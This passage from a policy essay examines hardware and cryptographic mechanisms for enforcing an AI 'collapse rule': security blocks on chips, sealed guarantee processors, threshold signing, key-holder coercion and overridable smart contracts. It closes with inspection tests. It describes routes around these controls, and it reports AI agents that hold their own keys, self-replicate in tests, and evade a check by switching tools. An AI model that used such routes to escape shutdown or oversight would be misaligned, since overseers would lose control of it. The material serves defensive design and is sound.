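Petrie's 2025 off-switch moves the check from firmware into the chip's circuits. Each security block runs the licence check described earlier, with its own nonce (a random number) and allowance. The block also contains a small piece of the chip's ordinary logic, which works only while the allowance is above zero. This could be a circuit that adds numbers, or a switch that sends data left or right depending on the first digit of its address. When the allowance runs out, the chip can no longer produce correct results.

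The circuit that checks signatures takes up most of a block. Petrie estimates that it needs about 9,000 logic gates, which brings each block to roughly 40,000 transistors. Adding 10,000 blocks to an H100 would add 400 million transistors to its 80 billion, an increase of only 0.5 percent.

The authoriser's public key is part of the wiring, so nobody can replace it with their own. The block stores no secrets, so an attacker gains nothing by scanning the chip or measuring its power draw. An enclave, by contrast, has to keep its attestation key secret, and researchers have repeatedly extracted such keys.

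If a block ever produced the same nonce twice, the owner could reuse the old licence. Petrie considers a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, and two licences per block per day for five years, which makes 3.65 trillion licences (the paper gives 36 trillion by mistake). A 128-bit nonce has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, so the chance that a new nonce matches one used for any of those licences is about one in 10^26. An attacker who could generate a billion nonces a second would need about 3 billion years, on average, to find a match. These figures only hold if the nonces are truly random. An attacker might disturb the generator to make it predictable, so Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness.

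### Why one broken block is not enough

An attacker usually needs to find only one weak point in a computer's defences, but Petrie argues that security blocks force the attacker to defeat most of them. Defeating one block restores only one adder or switch, while the other parts still stop working when their allowances run out. The attacker might manage without a few parts of the chip, but has to defeat the rest of the blocks without damaging the logic inside them.

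Suppose an attacker edits the circuits of a chip with 1,000 blocks, making one edit per block, and each edit succeeds 99 percent of the time. If the chip needs every block, the chance of unlocking it is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. With 10,000 blocks and a 99.9 percent success rate, the chance is about the same.

An attacker could edit a finished chip with a focused ion beam, which cuts and redraws the chip's wires. Petrie notes that the most common type of beam is too coarse for the smallest features of current AI chips. An attacker could also use glitching, where a voltage change or laser pulse makes a circuit skip a step. A glitch against a single check in firmware can be repeated until it works. Thousands of blocks that check their licences at different, random times are much harder to glitch, and each block could contain a detector that cancels its allowance after a disturbance.

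This protection disappears if the blocks share a design flaw, because one attack works on all of them. Until 2022, for example, some versions of the programming language Java accepted a signature made entirely of zeros. If the security blocks had the same flaw, anyone could unlock every chip. Petrie would therefore mix several designs on each chip. Some blocks would use a different signature method, and some would use no cryptography.

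A block without cryptography would share 10,000 secret bits with the authoriser, and each monthly licence would have to contain 50 of them, chosen at random by the block. After five years, an attacker might have seen half the secret. Forging a licence would then require guessing about 25 bits, which takes about a year at one guess a second. The block must also prevent an attacker from requesting new choices until it picks mostly known bits, because forging a licence would then take far less time.

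The chip's designers also have to put blocks on every route a calculation could take. If they miss one, the operator can rewrite the model's software to use only that route.

Petrie aims to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, mainly by a secret project with a budget of about 1 billion dollars. A collapse rule sometimes has to prevent the use of far fewer. If a machine could disable one block a minute, it would need a week for a chip with 10,000 blocks and 19 years for the example's 1,000 accelerators. But one copy of the model needs only eight accelerators, which would take eight weeks. That is much too slow for a model trying to escape today, but it may be fast enough for an operator who expects to earn 5 million dollars.

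### A second processor in a sealed case

Petrie and colleagues call their sealed design a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. An additional chip, the guarantee processor, sits between the AI chip and the rest of the computer and can inspect all the data and instructions that pass between them. Both chips and their memory are inside a tamper-proof case. If sensors detect an intrusion, a circuit erases the secrets on both chips, and it can also burn out fuses so that the AI chip never works again. This circuit is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

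The rule is software on the guarantee processor. One possible rule limits how much computation can be used to train a model. The processors attach a signed receipt to each intermediate result, recording how much computation went into it. Suppose three chips contribute 2, 3 and 4 units to a result. The next processor adds up the receipts and gets 9. If the limit is 10, it blocks any step that needs more than one more unit. It can also prove to an inspector that the total is below 10 without revealing the exact figure. The receipts need enough detail to prevent the same work from being counted twice.

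The rule in the example is harder to check at the accelerator, because the server's main processor and network card handle internet connections. Petrie and colleagues suggest that an early version could use a special network card as the guarantee processor for a whole server. That card could read the address of each connection. If the accelerators had no other way to send data out of the case, the operator couldn't avoid the check by laying a second cable. But a server at a permitted address could still forward the data elsewhere.

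The rules are software, so they can change. For example, a guarantee processor could require a firmware update every three months and block the AI chip if none arrives. If a set of rules expires, the chip could stop or fall back on a simpler set, such as a limit on how many chips may work together. Updates can fix badly written rules but also remove good ones.

David Dalrymple originally proposed using permanent firmware to limit future updates. For instance, it might block any update that made chips report to the authorities. Petrie and colleagues concluded that this was probably infeasible in early versions, because engineers would need exact definitions of terms such as "backdoor" and the permanent firmware would have to be almost perfect from the start. Without this limit, whoever holds the keys for signing updates could repeal the collapse rule.

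A binding commitment might suit the example better. The owner accepts a rule voluntarily but can't remove it for an agreed period, and outsiders can verify this. The operator could commit its 1,000 accelerators for a year in exchange for the key to the weights.

### Attacks that remain

The table compares the three designs with a server enclave, assuming that each works as intended.

| Attack | Server enclave | Firmware licence | Security blocks | FlexHEG |
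|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device on the server's memory bus | Breaks it | Doesn't affect the check | Doesn't affect the check | Can't reach the memory without opening the case |
| Glitching or editing the chip | Outside the manufacturers' threat models | One successful attack may be enough | Must defeat most blocks | Must first get past the sensors |
| Copying the weights | Encryption protects them until someone breaks the enclave | No protection | No protection | Encryption protects them outside the case |
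| Design flaw | The manufacturer can often patch it | The manufacturer can often patch it | Permanent in chips already made | Patch possible, except in permanent parts |
| Alteration before delivery | Can break it | Can break it | Can break it | Can break it |

Security blocks don't protect the model, so the operator could still steal the key to the weights with an interposer and run the model on accelerators without security blocks. FlexHEG could prevent this by receiving the key inside the sealed case.

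An update cannot remove a hard-wired check, but it cannot correct one either. If the authoriser's private key leaks, every chip with the matching public key will accept forged licences for the rest of its life. Petrie suggests limiting the damage by using different keys for different batches of chips.

None of the designs protects against a manufacturer that builds a bypass into the chip. Petrie proposes taking apart a sample of finished chips and comparing them with the published design. If an entire production run has been altered, examining one chip is enough to reveal it, as long as the examiners recognise the change. A few altered chips are much harder to find. A random sample would miss eight altered accelerators among the example's 1,000 as easily as one interposer among its 125 servers.

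Petrie and colleagues would make the whole flexHEG design public and monitor the factories that build it. But they expect early versions to have flaws, and they consider occasional physical inspections a practical necessity. Inspectors need to know where the chips are, so the owners would lose some of the privacy that the original idea was meant to provide.

### How close the designs are to working

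In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 mechanisms on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". A mechanism rated near-term still needs engineering but no fundamental research. One rated as requiring R&D is technically plausible but has no working prototype.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres | Currently deployable |
| Locating chips with software | Near-term |
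| Licences based on the security features of existing chips | Near-term |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Embedded off-switches | Requires R&D |
| Claims verified by flexHEG | Requires R&D |
| Disabling chips remotely | Requires R&D, and politically speculative |
| Several parties jointly approving a training run | Speculative |

The ratings are Ansari's own reading of published work, and where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious one. A chip maker may have made more progress than it has published.

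Parts of flexHEG already exist. Petrie and colleagues cite a prototype, built with ordinary enclaves, that tests an AI model while keeping the model secret from the tester and the test secret from the developer. Nvidia now has software that reports where its chips are. These tools could supply evidence for enforcing a collapse rule, but they don't stop a chip that breaks it.

Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for a security block once engineers add defences against glitching and side channels. But even at four times that size, 10,000 blocks would take up only 2 percent of an H100. Unlike some variants, the main design stores no secrets, so it needs less protection against side channels than Ansari implies.

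Ansari's main concern about flexHEG is that everything depends on one guarantee processor. All the AI chip's data has to pass through it, and nobody has published how much this would slow the chip down. The case must also let out the accelerator's heat, up to 700 watts for some versions of the H100, without leaving an opening for a probe.

Ansari argues that hardware should make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and criminal groups, and leave evidence when a state tampers with it, like the seals nuclear inspectors rely on. It doesn't have to withstand every attack by a state. That standard is reasonable for a treaty on large training runs, which last for weeks or months, but too weak to contain a model that can copy itself in 13 minutes. If an inspector finds a broken seal a month later, that can justify taking the deposit, but it is too late to bring the model back.

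### Nvidia's objection and the risk of sabotage

Nvidia rejected the idea publicly in August 2025, days after China's internet regulator questioned the company about possible back doors in its chips. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that Nvidia's chips do not have kill switches and should not have them. He argued that a built-in switch would help hackers and hostile states and damage trust in American technology. He did not object to optional software that the user controls, such as a feature that finds a lost phone.

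The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* similarly warns that an attacker who got into the mechanism might disable all the chips, including those that run hospitals, military systems and critical infrastructure, and endanger lives. Older chips might keep the flaw even after manufacturers fixed it in new ones. The Center also expects the mechanism to slow chips and reduce privacy, which could drive foreign customers to Chinese suppliers.

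Both Reber and the Center cite the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to listen in. In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw that let users keep the encryption but lock the government out. A 16-bit check was supposed to prevent this, but a computer could get past it by trying up to 65,536 values. The Center instead describes the flaw as a way for unauthorised people to get in. The example shows that users can evade a control built into a chip at least as clearly as it shows that strangers can abuse one.

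The risk of sabotage depends on the design. Petrie's security blocks have no "off" command. Someone who stole the authoriser's key could issue licences but not cancel them, and so could defeat the rule but not stop any chips. To stop the chips, a saboteur would have to block the licences, destroy every copy of the key or find a flaw in the blocks. Backup copies of the key and longer licences reduce the first two risks. FlexHEG is more exposed, because anyone able to sign its updates could tell every chip to stop.

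Reber's objection to a single point of control is harder to answer, because a chip with 10,000 blocks still depends on one authoriser unless several parties must sign each licence. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disabling political, not technical, because countries that import chips will not want the exporting country to be able to switch them off. Researchers have suggested requiring the consent of several governments, but Ansari found no detailed design for this.

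Part of the dispute is about consent. Reber was responding to proposals to put a switch in chips whether or not the buyer wanted one, whereas an operator that accepts a collapse rule in exchange for access to a model has agreed to it. But the rule still differs from the optional, user-controlled software he defended, because the operator must be unable to switch the rule off.

The concern about lost sales also has a partial answer. Petrie pointed out in 2024 that governments might let manufacturers sell licensed chips to customers who could not otherwise buy them. That would give manufacturers a reason to build the mechanism, though customers who can get an unrestricted chip elsewhere will probably still prefer it.

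### The years needed to replace older chips

Ansari cites an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms and another four years to spread them widely enough, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

Petrie's 2025 paper cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If this continued, and every new chip had the mechanism from a certain day, older chips would make up about a fifth of the total two years later and 4 percent after four years. But the older stock would already have grown 3.5-fold if the mechanism took 18 months to develop, or 28-fold if it took four years, and the operator would need only eight of those chips to run a copy of the model.

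A firmware update could reach chips that are already in use. Petrie suggested in 2024 that manufacturers could make the update a condition of the warranty, or the US government could make it a condition of buying more chips. The update would offer less protection against physical attacks than new hardware, but it would be available sooner.

Petrie and colleagues would build model locking into flexHEG, so that only approved chips can decrypt a locked model. This could make the older chips irrelevant for some models, but someone could still use them to train a new model or run one whose weights are already public.

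### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to passing a law on chip security, but it would not require any of these designs. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to prevent people from smuggling advanced AI chips to China. The 2025 text (Office of Rep. Huizenga, *Chip Security Act*, 2025) would have ordered a study of ways to change how illegally acquired chips work, which could have included switching them off.

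The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. In June, Huizenga offered a version of the bill as an addition to the annual defence bill. That version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), no longer mentions such a study. It states that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. It also leaves out chips in the United States.

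The June text would instead require a way to verify whether an exported chip has reached a forbidden destination. Inspections or regular declarations by a reliable company could be enough. Alternatively, the chip could answer signals from a trusted server. A signal can't travel faster than light, so the reply time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server. The Commerce Department would have a year to write the final rules, and could later require stronger mechanisms after further study.

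The chip industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives never put this assurance in writing, and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

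Nvidia's position on tracking has since changed. On November 30, 2026, it said it would require some foreign companies that rent out its accelerators to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report where the chips are. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes this as one of several measures Nvidia announced before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify in Congress about exports to China.

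Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by December 3, leaders of both chambers and the last committee chairman whose consent was needed had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the final defence bill. Eastland's sources said the chip measures had changed very little. Congress had not yet released or passed the bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

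A law that keeps the limits of the June text will not apply to the accelerators in the example if the hall is in the United States. If the hall is abroad, the authoriser might get better evidence of where the accelerators are, but it would still need the operator's agreement or another law to make the accelerators stop.

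## Who holds the keys and who can cancel the rule

A chip with a perfect licence check will still run for anyone who can sign a licence. In the invented example, the authoriser signs the licences, so the operator could defeat the rule by stealing the authoriser's key or bribing someone who can use it. Every other design in this field also depends on somebody who can sign, update or override something.

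| Mechanism | Who can override it | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Chip licence | Holders of the authoriser's private key | Sign licences after a breach, or refuse them without one |
| Rule in an enclave | Whoever approves new versions of the program | Give the key to the weights to a version without the rule |
| Attestation | The manufacturer | Sign false reports |
| Rule in firmware or on a guarantee processor | Holders of the key for signing updates | Install an update that removes the rule |
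| Smart contract | Its administrators, or most of the blockchain's nodes acting together | Change the rules or move the deposit |

### Theft, destruction and coercion

Petrie treats theft and destruction of the authoriser's keys as separate threats to the off-switch. To guard against theft, Petrie recommends keeping the keys in hardware security modules, restricting access to the rooms that contain them, and requiring a quorum, the minimum number of key holders who must act together. The authoriser also needs encrypted backups in different regions, because destroying every copy of the keys would stop the chips permanently.

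These precautions conflict, because every backup is another copy that could be stolen. Petrie's suggestion of a separate key for each batch of chips also adds copies. With ten batches and three backups of each key, the authoriser would have 40 copies to guard. A thief with one key, though, could unlock only one batch. That would hinder a thief who wants to train a large model, but a batch of 100 accelerators can still run several copies of the model in the example.

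A hardware security module makes a key hard to copy, but it signs whatever an authorised person or program submits, so somebody who threatens that person can misuse the key without copying it. The operator might demand a licence after a breach, or a saboteur might demand that the person refuse one in order to shut down a hospital that relies on the model. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) warn that an AI system with harmful goals might also manipulate a remote off-switch to disable other people's computers. They think remote enforcement may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high.

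### How threshold signing works

The simplest way to require a quorum is a multisignature. For example, five holders each have their own key, and the chip or contract checks that at least three have signed. Threshold signing uses a single key pair instead. Each holder has a share of the private key, and nobody has the whole key.

The shares are points on a curve. Suppose the secret is 7 and any three holders should be able to recover it. Choose a curve that has the value 7 at x = 0, such as

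f(x) = 7 + 2x + 3x².

The holders receive f(1) to f(5), which are 12, 23, 40, 63 and 92. Three points determine a quadratic curve, so the first three holders can calculate the secret, f(0) = 3 × 12 − 3 × 23 + 40 = 7. Many quadratic curves pass through any two points, and their values at zero differ. Real systems use very large numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime, so that two shares reveal nothing about the secret.

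If the holders combined their shares to recover the key and sign a licence, someone could copy the key from the computer that combined them. In threshold signing, each holder instead uses their share to calculate part of a signature. Three parts combine into an ordinary signature, and the whole key never exists in one place. The holders should also create the key jointly, because a single computer that created it and handed out the shares could keep a copy.

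Threshold signing suits Petrie's security blocks because they could check the combined signature without extra transistors. The holders can also issue new shares of the same key when somebody leaves, so the chips needn't change. But three people who kept their old shares could still sign together. A multisignature has the advantage of showing who signed, which investigators would want to know if a licence appeared after a breach. Petrie mentions multisignatures as one option but leaves approval by several independent parties to future work.

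### Two, three or four of five

Suppose five organisations hold the shares and three must sign each licence. A thief then needs three shares. The system stops if three holders refuse to sign or lose their shares, but if only two do, the other three can keep it running. In general, when k of n holders must sign, a thief needs k shares, and n − k + 1 refusals or losses stop the system.

The table assumes that each year, every holder has a 5 percent chance of having their share stolen and a 5 percent chance of losing it, independently of the other holders.

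| Signatures needed | Shares a thief needs | Refusals or losses that stop the system | Yearly chance of enough thefts | Yearly chance of enough losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of five | 2 | 4 | 2.3 percent | 0.003 percent |
| Three of five | 3 | 3 | 0.12 percent | 0.12 percent |
| Four of five | 4 | 2 | 0.003 percent | 2.3 percent |

Requiring four of the five signatures is safest against a dangerous model because any two holders can stop it, but those two could also demand money from the operator not to stop it. Sastry and colleagues discuss a similar system of votes and vetoes over risky training runs, which they compare to nuclear weapon locks that several people must open together. They note that this spreads power in one sense but may also give enormous power to everyone with a veto. Requiring three signatures is a reasonable compromise for the example, since two dishonest holders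 can neither keep the system running nor stop it.

Requiring every holder to take part is risky even without an adversary. Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* describes a 2025 online election at the International Association for Cryptologic Research. Three trustees each held a share of the decryption key, and all three shares were needed to read the results. One trustee lost his share, so the association had to cancel the election. Turner reported that it then switched to requiring only two of the three shares. When fewer shares are needed than exist, the remaining holders can replace a lost one, but only if somebody notices the loss, so holders should test their shares regularly.

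The low percentages in the table also depend on the holders failing independently. With 10-minute licences, they have to sign at least 144 times a day, so each needs a computer that checks the evidence and signs automatically. If all five computers run the same program, one flaw could expose every share. The holders should therefore use different software and suppliers. They should also be in different countries, so that no single government can compel three of them.

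### Thieves who never stole a key

The signers at Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, lost control of the platform without losing their keys. Drift had a five-person security council, and two members could approve any administrative action. According to *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring's account of the theft, North Korean agents posed as a trading firm from autumn 2025. They met Drift's staff at conferences, helped fix minor problems and deposited more than $1 million of their own money.

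The agents then tricked two council members into signing transactions that handed over control of the platform. A Solana transaction normally expires after about 90 seconds, but a feature called a durable nonce lets people sign one in advance and use it much later. On April 1, 2026, the thieves used the signed transactions and took about $285 million within minutes. Drift described "a rapid takeover" of the council's powers (Garcia, 2026, *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million*).

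Crowell & Moring recommends requiring approval from a majority of signers, such as three of five, and a delay of 24 to 72 hours between approving a major action and carrying it out. If a third signature had been required, the thieves would have had to deceive one more person, which they might have managed in half a year. A delay would probably have helped more, if someone had been watching for changes of control.

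The random nonces in Petrie's design would prevent anyone from collecting licences months ahead in this way. Approvals to change the rule have no such protection unless the designers add it, so they should also expire quickly if nobody uses them.

### How people change "immutable" contracts

*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency* (2025) repeats the usual view that nobody can alter a smart contract's code once it is on the blockchain, not even its creator. Many developers get around this by using two contracts. The first holds the money and the address of the second, which contains the rules. An administrator can replace this address with a different contract's address. The old code stays on the blockchain unaltered, but the first contract now follows new rules, which could return the deposit in the example to the operator.

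The administrator can be one person with a key, a security council, or all the project's token holders, who decide by vote. Allen and colleagues report that many organisations governed by token votes also have a council that can overturn the result. They also note that people can buy votes, and that a minority can decide the result when few members take part. An operator about to lose 10 million dollars could spend 9 million on votes to repeal the rule and still save 1 million.

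The Ethereum-based network Arbitrum used its council's powers in April 2026 after a theft from a project called KelpDAO. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains how the council froze 30,766 ether that the thief held there:

1. The council upgraded the contract that passes messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum, adding a function that could send a transaction in somebody else's name.
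2. It used the function to move the ether out of the thief's account without the thief's key.
3. It restored the original contract.

All of this happened in a single operation. A reply to the announcement pointed out that nine of the council's twelve members can make such upgrades, and that nothing restricts these upgrades to recovering stolen money. In the example, a council like Arbitrum's could presumably recover a burned deposit by sending a transaction in the name of the address that received it.

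The power to override a contract also attracts outside pressure. The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* reported that the council acted with input from law enforcement. North Korean hackers were suspected of the theft, and Charlie Gerstein, a lawyer for people to whom North Korea owes court-awarded damages, then served a restraining notice from a US court on Arbitrum's token holders (Gerstein, in *[Constitutional] AIP*). The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026) reported that 90.96 percent of votes favoured using the ether to repair the damage from the theft, but that the court order might prevent this. Serving the notice would have had little point if nobody had been able to move the ether.

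Freezing the ether took one operation, but Bankless calculated in *Arbitrum DAO approves $70M ETH release despite court imposed restraining order* that voting and waiting periods would delay its release by about 35 days. A collapse rule also needs a quick stop and a slower restart, but 35 days would be too long after a false alarm.

### The 2016 Ethereum fork

Even if a contract has no administrator, the people who run a blockchain's nodes can change its result by agreeing to run different software. Ethereum's node operators did so in 2016, after a theft from The DAO, an investment fund that operated as a smart contract. The contract paid out money before it updated the investor's balance, so in June an attacker was able to withdraw the same money repeatedly. The attacker moved about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million, into a second fund with the same rules. Those rules kept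 the ether there for several weeks.

The delay gave Ethereum's developers time to prepare new software. On July 20, 2016, nodes running it moved the ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. The change altered balances directly, without the attacker's signature, and left the theft and all other transactions on the record. The blockchain split, or forked, because some people refused to install the software and continued the original chain, now called Ethereum Classic, without the change.

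The fork shows that a contract's result is final only as long as the people running the nodes accept it, but it isn't evidence that victims can usually get a result reversed. The DAO held a large share of all ether, and the stolen money could still be recovered. In November 2017, a user accidentally disabled code that hundreds of wallets relied on, locking up more than 500,000 ether. Ethereum's users did not agree on a fork to release it. An operator who lost a $10 million deposit would have much less chance of persuading them.

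A fork would also create a problem for accelerators that depend on a blockchain's record. One blockchain might show that the operator had forfeited the deposit, and the other that it had not. Whoever decided which one the authoriser's computers should read could cancel the rule by choosing the blockchain that showed no forfeit.

### When to allow a cancellation

Anyone who can cancel a collapse rule could be pressured or deceived into doing so. But if nobody can cancel it, it will take effect even when it shouldn't. Suppose the hospital moves its records to a new server and the list of permitted addresses can't be changed. The first connection to that server would stop all 1,000 accelerators, and so would the first one after each restart.

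Part of the solution is to set different requirements for stopping the system, restarting it and changing the rule. The system should stop automatically, without anyone's approval. After a false alarm, the operator could appeal to the five key holders, and the system would restart if three of them agreed that no forbidden connection took place. They should not consider how useful the model is, or the operator could win every appeal by pointing to the hospital's patients. If the appeal takes three days, the operator pays 144,000 dollars in rent for idle accelerators.

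Changing the rule could require approval from four key holders and 30 days' public notice, during which any two holders could block the change. The notice period would give people time to discover a deception like the one at Drift. A change that only makes the rule stricter, such as removing an address from the list, could take effect immediately, because the worst likely result is an unnecessary stop.

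If the rule itself has a security flaw, announcing a repair under a long notice period would reveal the flaw 30 days before it is fixed. The authoriser could refuse licences in the meantime, which would cost the operator 1.44 million dollars in rent. A shorter notice period for urgent repairs would be cheaper, but a dishonest operator would then try to present every change as urgent.

The first stage of the penalty should also be reversible. The contract already waits before it burns the deposit, and the key to the weights can work the same way. The enclaves erase their copies when the trigger arrives, but the holders keep a backup in their hardware security modules. If the operator doesn't win an appeal in time, the contract burns the deposit and the holders destroy the backup. The penalty then takes effect even if the holders do nothing, so the rule remains automatic.

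While the backup exists, three holders can bring the model back, so the period for appeals should be short for a model that tried to copy itself. Destroying the key later is also harder to verify than burning money, because a holder might secretly keep a copy.

### Agents that hold their own keys

The tools that keep an operator from switching off a rule can also keep people from taking control of an AI system. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* describes an experiment from 2024 that did this on purpose. An AI agent called TEE_HEE ran in an Intel TDX virtual machine and posted on Twitter every 30 minutes. Its builders wanted to prove that no human was writing the posts, so they gave up access to its accounts:

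1. They gave the program in the enclave the password to an email account that had no recovery options.
2. The program replaced the password with one it had generated inside the enclave.
3. It changed the Twitter password in the same way, linked the account to the new email, and removed all phone numbers, connected apps and open sessions.
4. The hardware signed an attestation containing the account's name, as evidence that the program had taken over the account.

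The program also generated the private key to an Ethereum account inside the enclave. The builders could no longer post as the agent, reset its password or spend its money.

However, the developers had designed the program to reveal the account passwords to them after seven days so that they could regain control. They could also stop the agent at any time by unplugging the only machine it ran on. The language model ran outside the enclave, through a service called OpenRouter, so the agent would also have stopped working if OpenRouter had cut it off.

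Allen and colleagues make a similar distinction. A cryptocurrency wallet lets an agent make payments without asking anyone, but people can still shut down the servers it runs on. The unstoppable autonomous agents they warn of are those nobody can shut down. Somebody might build one deliberately, or an ordinary agent might escape and copy itself to other machines. In some tests cited in the survey, models copied themselves on a single machine. In others, they completed many of the steps needed to spread to outside servers but not all of them, and identity checks were a particular obstacle. Those results are probably out of date, because developers have since released much stronger models.

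Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that agents could soon be able to pay for and extend their own operation. Some of the necessary infrastructure exists. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) notes that decentralised networks already sell access to AI models through contracts. It also describes Spore.fun, a system launched in 2024 in which agents issue their own tokens to cover their costs and create successor agents. Some of these agents survived and others died out. People usually set up such agents to make money and keep an owner's key, so someone can still intervene in most of these agents' operation.

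Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) argue in *Trustless Autonomy* that these agents are independent because they own their private keys, which enclaves and smart contracts protect. The physical attacks described earlier could weaken that protection. Someone who has the agent's server can install an interposer and try to extract the agent's keys, or switch the server off. These steps help little if the agent has 20 copies in different countries and can pay for a new one whenever somebody finds an old one.

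People have to set up their means of control before the agent starts. They could set its passwords to be released after a fixed time, as TEE_HEE's builders did, or keep its money in a contract with a spending limit. Companies that rent out servers could also require an attestation that the agent's program stops without a licence, but an agent could rent from one that doesn't.

In the example, the authoriser should check for the same danger before it approves the program in the enclave. If the program lets the model create private keys that nobody else can reach, stopping the accelerators won't recover any money the model has earned. If the model has sent one of those keys to a copy of itself elsewhere, the copy can keep spending the money after the accelerators stop.

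## Testing whether the rule is really in force

Suppose the operator in the invented example announces that its system is finished. The 125 servers run the agreed program, the five key holders sign ten-minute licences, and the deposit is in the contract. An inspector who works for the authoriser must accept or reject the system. The inspector starts with the checks that need no equipment, because they can end the inspection early.

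### Naming the adversary and listing what must be trusted

The inspector first writes down which adversary the rule has to withstand. The description should be specific, such as "an AI system that controls all the host's software but has no accomplice in the server hall" or "the operator, whose technicians can open a server for an hour", rather than just "hackers". The system fails this check if its documents name no adversary, or name a weaker one than the rule is meant to withstand.

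The inspector then lists everything that must work correctly and everyone who must act honestly for the rule to hold, along with who can change each item. In the example, the list includes the processor maker's attestation keys, the firmware, the program in the enclave, the operating system around it, the device on the network cable, the landlord's guards and at least three of the five key holders. To avoid leaving something out, the inspector can follow one licence from the key holders' computers to an accelerator and note every program, device and person that handles it.

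If the adversary controls anything on this list that the rule needs, the inspector can reject the system without testing it. For example, *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026) describes a safety kernel, a separate program that must approve every important action of an AI agent. The paper assumes that the agent's host, the network and the systems holding the operator's keys are trustworthy. The kernel might therefore restrain an agent, but it can't bind an operator who wants to break the rule, and it isn't designed for an AI system that has already taken over the host.

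### Refusing a licence and cutting the network

Next, the authoriser refuses to renew the licences, without warning the operator, and the inspector times the stop. If the servers request a new ten-minute licence every two minutes, the accelerators should stop between eight and ten minutes later. The inspector should check this with a power meter and by sending the model questions, because the operator controls its own status screen. The system fails if even one server out of 125 still answers after ten minutes, because one server can run a copy of the model. It also fails if a server answers after restarting without a licence.

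One successful test is little evidence against rare failures. If the stop failed at random one time in ten, the chance of 29 successes in a row would be less than 5 percent. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 percent with the same confidence takes 299 successes in a row. If each test idles the whole cluster for 20 minutes, 299 tests cost about $200,000 in rent. Testing one server at a time costs about $1,600 but can miss a fault in shared equipment, so the inspector also needs a few stops of the whole cluster. These should come at unpredictable times, or the operator could prepare for them.

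The inspector then unplugs the connection to the authoriser. The accelerators should stop as quickly as before. If they don't, the cause could be a "temporary" exemption for lost connections or an unlisted backup licence server. The inspector should also test partial faults, such as delayed messages, a blocked refusal or an overloaded connection. Dobrin and Chmiel have not yet confirmed that the agent's software can always tell when an overloaded kernel has become unreachable. Finally, the inspector silences two of the three checks for forbidden connections. This should also stop the licences.

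### Restoring old state

While a licence is valid, the inspector copies everything the host can save from a server. After the licence expires, the inspector restores the copy, sets the clock back and restarts the server. The server should request a new licence and the key to the weights. The system fails the test if the model resumes without both, or if the authoriser sends the key to two virtual machines that claim to be the same one.

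The inspector repeats this with an expired licence, an earlier version of the rule and old firmware, all with genuine signatures. Dobrin and Chmiel ran similar tests on their kernel, which rejected expired permissions. They also deleted the latest entries from the kernel's decision log, and a hash of the whole log exposed the deletion.

Restoring files doesn't test whether someone can put old data back into a server's working memory. If the operator is among the adversaries, the inspector should have a laboratory try this attack on a spare server, using a device placed between the processor and the memory. It will probably succeed against today's server enclaves, but skipping the test would hide a known weakness.

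### Replacing a key holder

In a drill, one of the five key holders leaves, and the others issue new shares of the same key to themselves and a successor. The successor and any two others should then be able to sign a licence. The departed holder's old share should not work with two new ones. The system also fails the drill if one administrator can replace a holder alone, because that person could replace three holders and then sign anything.

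Any three old shares still work together, so at least three holders have to destroy theirs. The inspector can watch them do it but can't rule out hidden copies. The only complete remedy is a new key pair, which is impossible for chips that have the public key built into their wiring.

The inspector then takes holders offline. The system should keep running with two of them offline and stop when a third goes offline. If it still runs with three offline, somebody has lowered the quorum or has extra shares.

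### Looking for a path that avoids the rule

An operator could pass all these tests while running a second copy of the model elsewhere. Testers should therefore finish by looking for any way to use the model without a licence, including through unencrypted backups, maintenance ports, a second network cable or accelerators that need no licence. They get the rights that the named adversary would have, and the system fails if they obtain even one answer this way.

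Dobrin and Chmiel recount an example from the launch of Galileo Agent Control, a product that checks agents' actions from inside the agents' own software. An agent evaded a check on its output by taking the same action through a different tool. They argue that a check must lie on the only route to an action, so that the agent can't avoid it. Their kernel has four checkpoints, and the system can't be built if one is missing. Another program looks for actions that went ahead without passing the expected checkpoints.

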